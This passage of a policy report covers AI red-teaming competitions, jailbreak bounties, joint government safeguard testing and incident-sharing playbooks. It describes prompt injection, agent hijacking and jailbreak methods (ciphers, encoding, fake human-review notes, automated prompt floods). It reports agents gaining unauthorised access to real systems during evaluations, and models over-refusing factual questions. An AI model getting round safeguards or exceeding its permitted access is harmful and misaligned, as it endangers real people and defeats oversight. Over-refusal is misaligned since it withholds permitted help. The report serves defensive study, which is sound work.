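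In response, the Allen Institute added a warning to the model card that OLMo was not a substitute for professional advice, which is like publishing a software security advisory without a patch. McGregor and colleagues say the warning substantially reduces the chance of harm among responsible users, but they did not measure this. The model would still invent a statute when asked for one, and people who rely on a chatbot for legal research seem unlikely to read its model card first.

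The organisers reported other failures. They planned the event in three months and combined four pieces of software not built for the purpose. Testers had no field for marking an answer as harmful or harmless, and no list of accepted reports to learn from. The panel struggled to grade answers in Japanese and Korean, so on the second day it required submissions in English. This presumably hid some flaws, since safeguards are often weaker in other languages. The panel also needed legal advice and had to work out whether a chemical formula was dangerous. McGregor and colleagues recommend that developers forbid a use if they cannot judge reports about it.

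The most awkward problem was in how the test system handled harmful requests. When WildGuard detected one, the software prompted OLMo again with an added instruction to refuse, instead of inserting a refusal. This made jailbreaks easier, and the organisers discovered it only while processing reports. Many of the reports therefore described a weakness in how the two models were connected, which might not exist in other set-ups.

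The Allen Institute published the changes to the model card and planned to use the reports in later versions of OLMo and WildGuard. McGregor and colleagues wrote that it remained unclear what to disclose, when to disclose it, and which repairs the developer owes its users. These questions are largely settled in contests for ordinary software bugs. Pwn2Own, a hacking contest run by Trend Micro, added an AI category in 2025, and contestants found flaws in the database Redis and an Nvidia toolkit that received CVE numbers. The usual embargo and patch worked because the flaws were in conventional software around AI models.

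### Two million attacks on agents

Gray Swan, an AI security company, runs competitions on a much larger scale. From 8 March to 6 April 2025, it invited the public to attack AI agents that could use simulated tools. One agent acted as a medical clerk and had to keep each patient's records private from other patients. UK AISI was the main sponsor and handled appeals against the automated judges' decisions. Its American counterpart was a co-judge, and OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind were among the co-sponsors.

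A second competition, in late 2025, dealt only with prompt injection. To succeed, an attacker usually had to make the agent do something harmful and keep any sign of it out of the agent's final reply to the user. The table compares the two competitions. Figures for the first come from Gray Swan (2025) and *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025), and figures for the second come from *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026).

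| | Spring 2025 | Late 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | almost 2,000 | 464 |
| Models | 22 | 13 |
| Scenarios | 44 | 41 |
| Attempts | about 1.8 million | 271,588 |
| Successful attacks | about 62,000 | 8,648 |
| Successes per attempt | 3.4% | 3.2% |
| Most resistant model | Claude 3.7 Sonnet, 1.5% | Claude Opus 4.5, 0.5% |
| Least resistant model | Llama 3.3 70B, 6.5% | Gemini 2.5 Pro, 8.5% |
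| Prize money | $171,800 | $40,000 |

Developers have since released newer versions of most of these models, so the ranking is out of date. The low success rates can also mislead, because attackers can try again. In the first competition, every model eventually failed in every scenario. Organisers then collected 4,700 of the best attacks and ran them against 19 models, including two that had not taken part. The models failed in 20 to 60 percent of scenarios with one attack per scenario, and most failed in nearly all scenarios with ten. Instructions hidden in material the agent read succeeded in 27.1 percent of user sessions, compared with 5.7 percent for instructions typed into the chat.

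Claude Opus 4.5 did better in the second competition, failing in 13 of the 37 scenarios that counted towards the results. Larger or more capable models were not reliably safer in either competition. Training seems to matter more, since models from the same developer tended to have similar strengths and weaknesses.

Dziemian and colleagues tested whether attacks transfer between models by running 2,679 successful attacks against all the models. The 44 attacks that had succeeded against Claude Opus 4.5 worked between 44 and 81 percent of the time on each of the others. None of the attacks collected from Qwen3 VL, a much weaker model, worked on Opus. Attacks that succeed against the best-defended model are therefore the most useful to share with other developers, because they are likely to work on other models too.

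In the first competition, Gray Swan gave the co-sponsoring developers the full set of attacks. In the second, each participating developer received only the attacks on its own models and on open-weight ones. UK AISI and CAISI received the full data, while the public received the test software and 95 attacks on Qwen that did not work on any closed model.

Under the second arrangement, the attacks that transferred best went to Anthropic and two government institutes. This rule protects each company's secrets, but it also withholds the most useful warnings from its rivals. OpenAI would not receive an attack on Claude through the competition, even if the attack was likely to work on GPT-5. The institutes could warn the other developers, but CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* instead mentions using the data to improve CAISI's own security measurements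 and advise on future competitions. Customers also learn less than they might, because Gray Swan kept seven models in the first competition anonymous at the developers' request.

### Exercises with a government host

In autumn 2024 NIST opened an online red-teaming contest to any adult living in the United States. Humane Intelligence ran it, and 457 people enrolled. *Ask What Your Country Can Do For You* (Kennedy, Patlak and colleagues, 2025) describes how participants tried to make a meal planner give harmful advice, a travel adviser get its facts wrong, and a film guide reveal spoilers.

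The organisers drew on the 30 highest scorers for a second exercise, held in person in October at CAMLIS, a conference on machine learning and information security in Arlington, Virginia. Two teams attacked products that four companies had volunteered. They also judged whether NIST's list of generative AI risks (AI 600-1) helped in planning attacks.

The teams found 139 new ways around the systems' safeguards, according to The Decoder's *Political pressure reportedly kept a major AI vulnerability study under wraps*, which relays a WIRED investigation. The targets included Meta's Llama model and a video avatar tool from Synthesia. Some of Llama's safeguards failed in languages such as Marathi and Gujarati. Participants also found parts of AI 600-1 too vague to use. Company representatives attended, so they had a chance to learn about the flaws in their products.

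Other developers had no such chance because the teams' report documenting the vulnerabilities was never published, as a participant confirms in *unofficial publication* (2025). Anonymous sources familiar with the matter told WIRED that officials held it back to avoid a clash with the incoming Trump administration. NIST declined to comment. A former NIST employee said that publishing such studies had been "very difficult" under President Biden as well. Kennedy and colleagues, several of whom work at Humane Intelligence, describe how the exercise worked but give no figures for its findings, so outsiders cannot check the count of 139 or learn what the methods were.

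Singapore's exercise had a better outcome. In late 2024, the country's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA) worked with Humane Intelligence to test language models for cultural bias, both online and in person. The *Global Index on Responsible AI* (2026) reports that the exercise covered nine countries and ten Asia-Pacific languages, and that testers used a list of biases suited to the region. IMDA published its evaluation report in 2025.

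Singapore's government could also use the results to develop new automated tests, which any developer could run on a later model. Few companies accept reports of bias through their disclosure programmes, so an event like this may be the only formal way to report such flaws to them. Kennedy and colleagues, who include an IMDA employee, argue that other countries could easily adopt the method. That seems plausible, although they do not report whether any has tried.

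### What Anthropic's bounties produced

Anthropic has published unusually detailed figures on one of its jailbreak bounties, which it ran through the bounty platform HackerOne. Participants looked for universal jailbreaks that would get Claude 3.5 Sonnet to give information about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. New filters, which Anthropic had built from written rules about such weapons, protected the model. Answers had to be detailed to count, and an automated grader compared them with those from a version of the model without safeguards.

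*Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) estimates that 183 active participants spent 4,720 hours red-teaming, or about 26 hours each. According to the paper, the filters withstood universal jailbreaks over that time. The total number of hours is uncertain, with a 90 percent interval from 3,242 to 7,417, because it is based on a survey of participants. Anthropic paid $50 per response and spent just under $3,000, so it had fewer than 60 responses. The paper acknowledges that participants may have overstated their hours.

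Anthropic changed the rules for a later bounty on a new, two-stage version of the filters. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) describes a higher top reward and a bonus for each additional answer containing at least 75 percent of the detail an unprotected model would give. Anthropic replaced four of the eight test questions and asked participants to record how they developed their attacks and how long this took. It also showed them test questions and grading rubrics, and found that the submissions improved. This supports Barton-Cooper and Gleave's demand that developers publish their rubrics, since clear criteria appear to help both the company and the finder.

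The same revision cut the rewards for jailbreaks that got answers to only a few questions. Universal jailbreaks are more dangerous, so it makes sense to pay more for them. But a criminal may need the answer to only one question, and a researcher who finds a narrow jailbreak now has less reason to report it.

Other developers can learn from the two papers how Anthropic tested its filters, but Anthropic's bounty terms prohibit participants from sharing the jailbreaks they find. OpenAI does not appear to have published comparable results for its biology bounties.

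### What a competition can miss

Although a successful attack proves that a flaw exists, failed attacks are very weak evidence that a model is safe. In Gray Swan's second competition, the largest family of similar attacks worked in 21 of the 41 scenarios and on nine models with only small changes of wording. All 63 attacks in that family came from one participant. If that person had not entered, the nine models might have looked safer than they were.

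The participants also did not seem to be running out of successful attacks. For every model, the number of successes rose roughly in a straight line with the number of attempts. If few flaws remained, the line should have flattened. This evidence is weaker than it looks because Gray Swan removed only exact duplicates, so a slightly reworded attack counted as new, and participants may have been reusing the same few methods. Still, the figures give no reason to think that a longer competition would have found no further successful attacks.

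What people find also depends on what they usually look for. The OLMo model card left almost any use of the model open to challenge, yet the great majority of reports at DEF CON were about getting past the filter. The CSET prize-winner thinks red teaming is "still very ad-hoc" because the experts and statistics it requires vary by product. The winner also distrusts the percentages in model cards. A model may refuse 95 percent of toxic questions overall but only 90 percent of those about left-handed people, and it is hard to say whether that gap should count as a flaw.

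A competition can also make models look less secure than they are in practice. Gray Swan's participants could read the conversation they were attacking and knew exactly which action they had to trigger. A real attacker would have to guess much of this. Dziemian and colleagues therefore warn against treating their attack success rates as a measure of security in ordinary use.

The organisers of these events concede much of the criticism. According to *What an Effort to Hack Chatbots Says About AI Safety* (2024), researchers at Humane Intelligence said after the 2023 event, which covered only text, that public red teaming could not replace other measures. Kennedy and colleagues agree that red teaming is not a cure-all, but they defend public exercises, arguing that a company's own testers are often too similar to one another and rely on the company's categories of harm. A larger and more varied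 group will notice other problems, as the legal advice case suggests.

In announcing *Generative Red Team 3*, AI Village argues that no developer can anticipate every attack, and that software security deals with this by letting anyone look for flaws and disclose them. This is a good argument for using the same approach to find flaws in AI models, but it does not help a buyer who wants to know whether a particular model is safe enough.

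Gray Swan mainly responds by repeating the competition with new scenarios and current models. It had held six rounds by August 2026, according to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) from the AI developer Reflection. Reflection is also co-sponsoring a three-week bounty for prompt injections against agents that companies have already deployed, which should make the conditions more realistic.

New scenarios prevent developers from preparing for the test, but they also make the rounds hard to compare, because a lower attack success rate might mean that the models have improved or that the tasks have become harder. Rerunning old attacks partly solves this. When Dziemian and colleagues tried theirs on Gemini 3 Pro, which had not been in the competition, 16 percent worked, compared with 45 percent on Gemini 2.5 Pro. The newer model resisted those attacks better, but nobody had yet had the chance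 to design attacks for it.

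## Joint testing by government institutes and AI developers

Attacks collected in a competition go out of date as developers release new models. Government testers who have an ongoing agreement with a developer can attack a safeguard before release, wait for the fix, and attack it again. UK AISI and its American counterpart CAISI have worked this way with OpenAI and Anthropic. This is the closest arrangement tried so far to the joint testing Audrey Tang has called for, with government institutes as go-betweens, although the findings go mainly to the developer whose product failed.

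### Two flaws in ChatGPT Agent

ChatGPT Agent, which OpenAI released in July 2025, can visit websites and carry out tasks there for its user. CAISI received early access, which helped its team understand how the system was built, and later attacked the released version. According to OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025), the team found two new security vulnerabilities. Under certain circumstances, these could have let a sophisticated attacker take remote control of the computer systems the agent could reach during a session, and then impersonate the user on other websites where the user had logged in.

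CAISI initially thought the product's other security measures would prevent anyone from exploiting the two flaws. It later got around those measures by combining the flaws with agent hijacking, a form of prompt injection in which an attacker takes control of an agent's actions. The combined attack worked about half the time. CAISI had used ChatGPT Agent to help look for the flaws. It reported the attack immediately, and OpenAI fixed the problem within one business day.

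An engineer who looked only at the two software flaws could reasonably have given them a low priority, as CAISI nearly did, and a specialist in prompt injection might have seen only a familiar weakness. The danger became clear because one team had both kinds of skill. Companies that send reports of security bugs and AI misbehaviour to separate channels, as OpenAI's bounties now do, could miss such a combination unless the people who read the reports talk to each other.

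The fix was probably quick because part of the multi-step attack relied on ordinary software on OpenAI's own servers, and blocking one step was enough to stop it. OpenAI does not say which step it blocked or whether CAISI attacked the repaired product.

It also omits the number of attempts behind the 50 percent figure. If CAISI had succeeded in 10 of 20 attempts, for instance, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 27 to 73 percent. That uncertainty would matter to an outside researcher today, because someone who succeeded in 9 of 20 attempts at the same hijacking attack would miss the threshold for OpenAI's Safety Bug Bounty. The researcher could still report the two software flaws to the company's security bounty, but might not be able to show why they mattered.

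### How a finding travelled from UK AISI to a fix

UK AISI's work with OpenAI lasted longer and dealt with a kind of flaw that is harder to fix. In May 2025 the institute began attacking the safeguards meant to stop ChatGPT Agent and GPT-5 from helping with biological misuse. Besides the model itself, these safeguards included separate models that monitored for dangerous content, and OpenAI could ban the accounts of users who repeatedly triggered these monitors. UK AISI looked for universal jailbreaks that would get past every layer.

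OpenAI gave the testers access to non-public prototypes of safeguards, versions of its models with some guardrails removed, and its internal guidance on what counts as biological misuse. It also switched off certain protections, including the system that bans accounts, so that the testers could examine one layer at a time and continue after being caught.

Perhaps the most useful privilege was access to the monitoring models' chain of thought, the text in which such a model works through a problem before giving a verdict. Testers who can read this text can see why a request was blocked, whereas outsiders learn only that something stopped it. When these testers report a failure to the developer, they can also say whether it comes from a small gap in the rules or a deeper misunderstanding.

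The work went in rounds, with UK AISI probing a prototype, OpenAI strengthening it, and UK AISI trying again. The two teams met roughly once a week through the release of ChatGPT Agent in July and GPT-5 in August, and OpenAI built special configurations to follow up on particular results. UK AISI submitted more than a dozen detailed vulnerability reports, and OpenAI triaged all of them. Some led to engineering changes in the product, some to corrections in how OpenAI enforced its policies, and others to further training for the classifiers that label content as acceptable or dangerous.

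Some reports described configuration mistakes that let harmful material enter or leave the product without moderation. OpenAI could correct these much as it would correct a software bug. Other reports described universal jailbreaks against the monitors, some found by hand and some by automated search. OpenAI used these jailbreaks as a test set to measure whether each change made the monitors more robust. This partly answers Google's objection that jailbreaks take too long to fix, because a report can be useful before the developer has solved the whole problem.

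By the end, UK AISI judged that the full system had become substantially stronger. It could still find universal jailbreaks, but they required sophisticated techniques, and developing them set off many alarms. OpenAI argues that its monitoring would therefore probably flag a real attacker, who would eventually lose their account. This argument holds for attackers who have to experiment on OpenAI's own service, but it is weaker for those who copy a finished jailbreak or develop one on another company's model and find that it transfers.

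### Patches and redesigns at Anthropic

Anthropic published its own account, *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI*, on the same day, 12 September 2025. According to this account, both institutes tested the filters that the company had also included in its public bounty. They tested several early versions and the filters protecting Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 before those models came out.

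Anthropic gave the testers access similar to what OpenAI gave. It supplied models with protections ranging from none to full, so the testers could develop an attack on an undefended model and then adapt it to each added defence. It also showed them the classifiers' scores for each message, how the safeguards fitted together, and a list of weaknesses it already knew about. With that list, the testers presumably avoided spending weeks rediscovering old flaws, as participants in a public contest often do.

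The two companies' findings range from mistakes that an engineer could correct in a day to problems that required a new design:

| What the testers found | Developer | What the developer did |
|---|---|---|
| Two software flaws that worked in combination with agent hijacking | OpenAI | Fixed the attack within one business day |
| Settings that let content bypass moderation | OpenAI | Changed the product's configuration |
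| Universal jailbreaks against monitoring models | OpenAI | Strengthened the monitors and measured them against these jailbreaks |
| False notes claiming that a person had reviewed the content | Anthropic | Patched the weakness |
| Harmful requests disguised with ciphers or altered characters | Anthropic | Improved detection of disguised content |
| A universal jailbreak that encoded the whole exchange | Anthropic | Restructured the safeguards |
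| A universal jailbreak that an automated system had refined from a weaker one | Anthropic | Was still using it to improve the safeguards in September 2025 |

The restructuring is the most informative of these cases. Anthropic could have trained its filter to recognise the one jailbreak, but it decided that other attacks of the same class would get through, so it changed the design. A company has less reason to go that far when a stranger reports a single jailbreak than when government testers return every week with a new variant, showing that a narrow patch has failed.

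Anthropic says sustained work uncovers more complex weaknesses than a single evaluation, and at critical times it kept in touch with the testers daily. It still sees a use for public bounties, which bring in many varied reports from a larger group of people. Neither company published what either form of testing cost, so outsiders cannot tell which finds more for the money. Anthropic also does not say which institute found which weakness, or how long any repairs took.

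### Six hours against GPT-5.5

UK AISI also tested the safeguards against hacking in OpenAI's next generation of models. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026), published on 23 April, describes red teaming for advanced cyber and biological abilities, and feedback from nearly 200 early-access partners. UK AISI nevertheless found a universal jailbreak for the model's cyber safeguards. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* reports that the jailbreak drew out prohibited content for every malicious request OpenAI had supplied. It also worked in longer exchanges in which the model acted as an agent.

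The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests* reports that the jailbreak took six hours to develop. This figure is not directly comparable with the thousands of hours that participants in Anthropic's bounty spent without finding a universal jailbreak, because UK AISI's testers do this work full time and were attacking another company's safeguards on another subject. The six hours are best read as the time a skilled and practised team needs, and an ordinary criminal would probably need longer.

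OpenAI updated its safeguards several times after receiving the result. UK AISI could not verify how well the final version worked, so the public record of this case ends with those updates. In the 2025 work, UK AISI could judge that the safeguards had improved because it tested them repeatedly. Without a retest, a developer's claim that it has fixed a jailbreak is only slightly more reliable than its earlier claim that the safeguards worked.

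A New York Times report carried by The Indian Express in May 2026 describes a test in which four members of the team, working in a government building in London, asked a chatbot for help with a biological weapon. It refused, so they used their own algorithm to send it thousands of automated prompts until it complied. The newspaper agreed not to name the chatbot. The institute has found major gaps in the safeguards of every leading model it has tested, including Claude and Google's Gemini. Xander Davies, who leads the red team, said companies try to fix what his team finds and then report back.

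Developers have begun to automate the same search. In its system card for GPT-5.6, OpenAI says it looked for universal jailbreaks using the equivalent of more than 700,000 hours on an A100, a widely used AI chip, or about 80 years on a single chip. This effort shows that OpenAI took the problem seriously, but a large search can still miss a method that a person would think of, so the company also used outside testers.

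### Warnings for people who cannot fix the model

UK AISI also measures what models can do without safeguards. In December 2026 it published results from Zero Energy, a simulated company network it had built to be hard to break into. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra took control of the target in every run they completed. The older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. Because the safeguards were off, the results do not show what a member of the public could get the models to do.

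A typical successful run by GPT-6.2 Astra took 15.4 hours and cost $168. The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026) gives a time of just over five hours, presumably for the fastest run. The network had taken five months to build.

OpenAI cannot fix a finding like this as it fixed ChatGPT Agent, because the ability to attack a network is largely the same as the ability to test one. The people who most need the warning are those who run networks, so the NCSC, which had helped review the simulated network's design, advised British organisations to revisit their risk assessments. Peter Haigh, the NCSC's deputy chief technology officer, added that the test did not prove that AI could reliably break into any well-defended organisation.

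UK AISI calls the results a lower bound on the models' abilities, because the models might do better with a larger budget or human help. But some features of the test made the attack easier. The network had no human defenders, one of Windows' main protections was off, and a mistake in the router's settings gave the models a better starting position than UK AISI had intended. UK AISI published these shortcomings with the results, and a company needs both to judge the risk.

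### Who publishes, and what stays private

Most of what the public knows about the 2025 findings comes from the companies whose products failed. UK AISI's own statement, *How we're working with frontier AI developers to improve model security*, is a few paragraphs long and refers readers to the companies' posts for details. Even UK AISI's verdict that OpenAI's safeguards had become much stronger is reported in OpenAI's words. The companies chose which examples to describe, and in nearly all of them the problem was fixed. OpenAI says it triaged more than a dozen reports but doesn't say how many led to fixes.

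There is no reason to think the examples are false, and UK AISI would probably have objected to a serious distortion. The choice of examples still matters, because nobody publishes a count of how many flaws the institutes reported to AI developers remain unfixed, as Project Zero does for the flaws it reports to software vendors.

UK AISI has been more open about GPT-5.5 and Zero Energy, but it shares much of its other research only with certain agencies and companies. It has no regulatory power, so it cannot require a developer to fix a flaw, and companies do not tell it how they train their leading models. With £360 million in backing and about 100 staff, it has more influence than most such bodies, but developers can still refuse its requests.

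The American institute changed its name in autumn 2026 to the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). In November the Associated Press reported that it had no permanent leader and had stopped publishing its research. Congress had begun asking in August why the center's reports on AI systems were no longer appearing. Two former officials said that a White House office had asked the center's officials to report to it informally, according to the AP story carried by ABC News, *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026).

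Some critics fear that the White House could soften or suppress findings that embarrass the industry. Others think the closer connection might bring more attention and money to the center, which receives $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's budget. Both views could be right. It is hard to judge how much the new arrangement has changed because the two former officials spoke anonymously.

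The center still publishes occasionally. In October it and two other US agencies issued guidance on incidents during AI training and testing. The same month its partner Scale AI, which prepares data and tests for AI developers, published an outline of DualChem, a chemistry test of 600 questions whose answers could serve a good or a harmful purpose. Scale tried it on about 30 models and found that they usually answered even when they identified a question as having both kinds of use.

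FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* explains that Scale keeps the test data private because models learn tests that circulate widely. If a developer trained on the 600 questions, a good score would no longer show that its model handled similar questions well. Testers can therefore keep questions secret and still publish scores, and this approach would also work for the institutes' jailbreak findings. Like the proposed clearinghouse, the institutes could withhold the prompts and publish statistics, including how many fixes survived a retest.

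### Sharing across borders

Two institutes already test the same companies' products, and more could join them. Australia, Canada, China, France, India, Japan and Singapore have formed broadly similar bodies. They have tried working together mainly on openly available models, which they can test without a company's permission.

In 2025 Singapore led a joint exercise with government testers from Japan, Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Kenya, South Korea and the United Kingdom. They tested two open-weight models in ten languages, including English, Cantonese, Farsi, Kiswahili and Telugu. More than 6,000 newly translated prompts covered five categories of harm: privacy, violent crime, non-violent crime, intellectual property and resistance to jailbreaks. An AI model judged the answers, and people who knew the languages checked them.

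The safeguards' effectiveness varied by language and type of harm, and the AI judge's reliability also varied. An unreliable judge is a problem for any shared system. If it misclassifies a dangerous answer in Telugu as a refusal, the model will look safer in Telugu than it is, and a developer who runs the same automated check will miss the problem. The participants recommended culturally appropriate translations and clearer instructions for the human reviewers.

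A network of institutes can grade answers that the DEF CON panel could not, such as those in Japanese and Korean, because each member supplies people who speak its languages. In this exercise, the members shared a method and a set of prompts, and a method is much less sensitive than a working attack on a product that millions of people use. The exercise shows that institutes can agree on what to measure, but it did not test whether they would trust one another with an embargoed jailbreak.

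### Sharing between rivals

None of the 2025 accounts from OpenAI, Anthropic and UK AISI describes an institute finding a jailbreak in one company's safeguards and warning the other company. UK AISI was testing both companies at the time, so it was well placed to notice a shared weakness. It may have passed on such warnings privately. But the deep access that makes the testing productive also gives each company reason to insist on confidentiality, because a good report may reveal how its filters work.

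Deep access can also make findings less useful to other developers. Anthropic says that some of the jailbreaks were tailored to its defences, and these are less likely to work on a rival's product. The tools for finding attacks are easier to reuse. A system that refines weak jailbreaks into strong ones could be used on any developer's model, and the institutes can do this without revealing anything about the last company they tested.

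In the summer of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic also each ran their internal safety tests on models the other had released, and both published the results. FoxxeLabs' *Anthropic Weakens Safety Commitments as Competitive Pressures Mount* calls this the first joint safety evaluation between major AI developers. It quotes Anthropic's finding that OpenAI's reasoning models o3 and o4-mini were "aligned as well or better than our own models overall".

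Anthropic was more worried about GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, which complied more readily with harmful requests from simulated users. OpenAI found that Claude models refused to answer up to 70 percent of the questions in a test of factual accuracy. These refusals limited false statements but would frustrate users who wanted an answer. OpenAI's reasoning models refused less often and made more mistakes.

Each company learned how its models looked to people with different tests and priorities, which its own staff could not have told it. But the models had all been on the market for some time, so neither company had to show its rival an unreleased product. Tang's plan requires companies to do so, and the exercise did not test that part of the plan. Each company also knew that both would publish, which gave it some reason to be polite.

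AI developers can share defences more easily than attacks. Anthropic developed a classifier for dangerous conversations about nuclear technology with the US National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), which has secret knowledge that no AI company could gather alone. In *Developing nuclear safeguards for AI through public-private partnership*, Anthropic promised to share its approach through the Frontier Model Forum so that other developers could build similar safeguards with the NNSA. A rival that follows the approach gains protection without learning how anyone got past Claude. However, the rival does not learn about weaknesses it has not thought of, as it could from a shared jailbreak.

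### A voluntary framework that nobody has seen

Everything described so far depends on the developers' consent. The US government has tried to formalise its testing while keeping it voluntary. An executive order of 2 June 2026 called for a framework to measure how well the most advanced American models can hack. *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models' hacking powers* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that, according to a White House official, the framework was finished by its deadline at the start of August and talks on the next steps had begun. The tests are meant to take place before a model's wide release.

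The White House did not publish its voluntary framework for testing AI models. It also did not disclose how testers would measure the models or when companies would start using the framework, according to Wang's *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps* (2026). CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026) reported on 10 September, more than a month later, that the text was still unavailable.

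There is a stronger case for keeping the test questions secret, as with DualChem, than for keeping the rules secret. Without the rules, outsiders cannot tell whether a developer that took part had to fix anything, or whether the government would warn other companies about a weakness it found. They also cannot check a company's claim to have followed the framework.

### When the tests themselves cause harm

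On 30 July 2026, Anthropic reported three incidents in which Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real computer systems during evaluations. Because of these incidents, the company temporarily halted external cyber evaluations and planned an independent review with METR, a non-profit that measures the abilities of AI systems.

UK AISI gave AI agents internet access during a cyber evaluation so that they would have the same tools as a real attacker. In a small number of runs, the agents used this access for purposes outside their task, including sustained action against real people. UK AISI reported the incident in August and paused its highest-risk cyber evaluations.

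AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026), published on 1 October, describes the changes the institute made before resuming the work. With help from the NCSC, it restricted internet access, began monitoring evaluations as they ran, and reconsidered how it designs them. Most evaluation work could then resume, although some of the security improvements were unfinished.

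A human tester can usually follow a disclosure programme's rules against causing damage, but an agent may not. Restricting the agent's internet access makes an accident less likely but also makes the test less like a real attack. During the pauses, developers were still finishing new models that the institutes would normally have tested.

### The dispute over British access

In April 2026 UK AISI was the only government body outside the United States to receive Anthropic's Mythos model for safety testing, and it published its findings six days after Anthropic announced the model. But by September Anthropic had not given the institute a newer version, Claude Mythos 5.1, which it said was available only to a set of US organisations.

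On 24 September Politico reported that the White House's Office of the National Cyber Director had asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to share their newest models with UK AISI until the US government had tested them. In Mint's *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic's new AI models*, a senior US official said the government wanted to make sure American systems were secure before partners received the models. The official described this as existing policy for every new frontier model. Earlier in the year the administration had blocked Anthropic from releasing its latest models to foreign nationals.

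OpenAI and Anthropic said little about the White House request to withhold models from a UK agency. OpenAI declined to comment to Bloomberg, but a British official confirmed the request in the same report, published in Business Standard as *Donald Trump tells OpenAI, Anthropic to withhold models from UK agency*. Neither company responded to ITPro before it published *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026). Anthropic declined to comment on Politico's report, but it had said in its post announcing Mythos 5.1 that it was working with the US government to extend access to more domestic and international partners as soon as possible, according to enikos.gr's *Ο Λευκός Οίκος ζήτησε από τις OpenAI και Anthropic να μην διαθέσουν*.

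UK AISI's director, Henry de Zoete, had already acknowledged in a letter to a parliamentary committee that the institute lacked access to Mythos 5.1. He wrote that it still received some of the world's most capable models before release, including GPT-6 Astra, which it had tested. The British government said it continued to work closely with the United States and both companies, and that no country could tackle the risks alone.

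The American request, like an embargo, gave the people responsible for vulnerable systems time to protect them. But the delay can remove much of the benefit of a second tester. As eWeek's *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* points out, a review after launch can still find problems, but too late for the developer to change the safeguards before anyone uses the model. Whether the request did harm therefore depended on how quickly the US government finished its own tests, for which it had published no timetable.

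On 11 October the Telegraph reported that the Trump administration had already reversed the restriction. The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026) relayed the report and added that OpenAI, Anthropic and Trump's representatives had not immediately responded. On 12 October Britain's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, confirmed that UK AISI would be able to test leading models before release. Asked how durable the agreement was, he said that a country relying on another's technology had to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome", according to NDTV Profit's *UK To Evaluate AI Models Before Release, Reversing Trump Policy*.

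The Zero Energy results suggest that OpenAI kept cooperating after the dispute, since they include GPT-6.2 Astra with its safeguards disabled, a version ordinary customers cannot get. They include no Anthropic models. The Jakarta Post reports that UK AISI plans to run further tests on other companies' models, and it will again need each company's agreement for a test of this kind.

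## Tabletop exercises and written playbooks for sharing incidents

Joint testing is meant to find flaws before an attacker does. When an attack happens anyway, the people who notice it need to know whom to tell, how soon, and how much they may reveal. The United States rehearsed sharing this information in 2024 and then wrote a procedure for it, and officials in three European countries have held rehearsals since. In September 2026 the Australian government had to do this in a real incident, after an OpenAI agent broke into one of its websites.

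### Two exercises in 2024

On 13 June 2024 CISA held the US government's first tabletop exercise with private companies on AI security incidents. More than 50 specialists met for four hours at a Microsoft office in Reston, Virginia. The Joint Cyber Defense Collaborative (JCDC), the partnership through which CISA plans with companies, led the session. CISA named thirteen participating companies, including OpenAI, Microsoft, Nvidia and Amazon Web Services, and five government bodies, including the FBI and the National Security Agency. It did not name Anthropic, Google or Meta, but said other leading technology firms also took part.

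The participants talked through an attack on an AI-enabled system and had to work out what to tell one another and through which channels. According to CISA's *Joint Cyber Defense Collaborative (JCDC) Artificial Intelligence Cyber Tabletop Exercise Series*, the organisers wanted to learn what companies and agencies could usefully share, how companies respond to an incident with several stages, and where their plans fall short.

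Scale AI hosted the second exercise later that year. It included operators of critical infrastructure (essential services such as power and banking) who were building AI into their operations. They tested a draft of CISA's playbook. Their presence made the rehearsal more realistic, because a bank that uses a model may see the damage before the developer does, even though the developer understands the model best. CISA counted about 150 specialists across the two exercises.

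Less is known about what went wrong in the rehearsals. Participants told Axios that an attack on an AI-enabled system would need a different playbook from a typical hack (*Microsoft, OpenAI, Nvidia join feds for first AI attack simulation*, 2024). Cisco, the network equipment maker, concluded from the first exercise that companies and agencies needed robust ways to exchange information quickly and securely. It also warned that attackers increasingly target the open-source models and software libraries that companies use to build AI products.

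These lessons are sensible but general, and most of the companies quoted in CISA's announcement simply praised the event. CISA made the scenarios available but does not appear to have published an account of where participants got stuck. As with the closed meetings after Taiwan's CODE exercises, outsiders have to judge the rehearsals mainly by what followed, in this case the playbook.

### What the playbook asks companies to share

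CISA published the AI Cybersecurity Collaboration Playbook in January 2025 for companies that develop, supply or use AI systems. It explains how they can voluntarily report incidents and vulnerabilities, and what the agency may do with the information.

The playbook covers whom to contact and what to say, but contains no collection of attacks to try on a model. It therefore meets only part of Audrey Tang's proposal, in which governments would also share red teams' attack methods with one another.

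A company can share information before anything has gone wrong, such as when it notices suspicious activity or learns of a new attack method. Once it has an incident or vulnerability to report, it can use a checklist of the details others would need, including what happened, when and how somebody noticed, which AI systems were affected, what technical traces the attacker left, and what the company has done to contain the damage. Staff will rarely know all of this on the first day, but even a partial report can help another company look for the same traces.

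The sender marks each report under the Traffic Light Protocol, which security teams use widely. Red restricts information to the people who receive it directly. Amber lets them pass it on within their organisation and to clients who need it, and green lets them tell the wider security community. Information marked clear can go to anyone.

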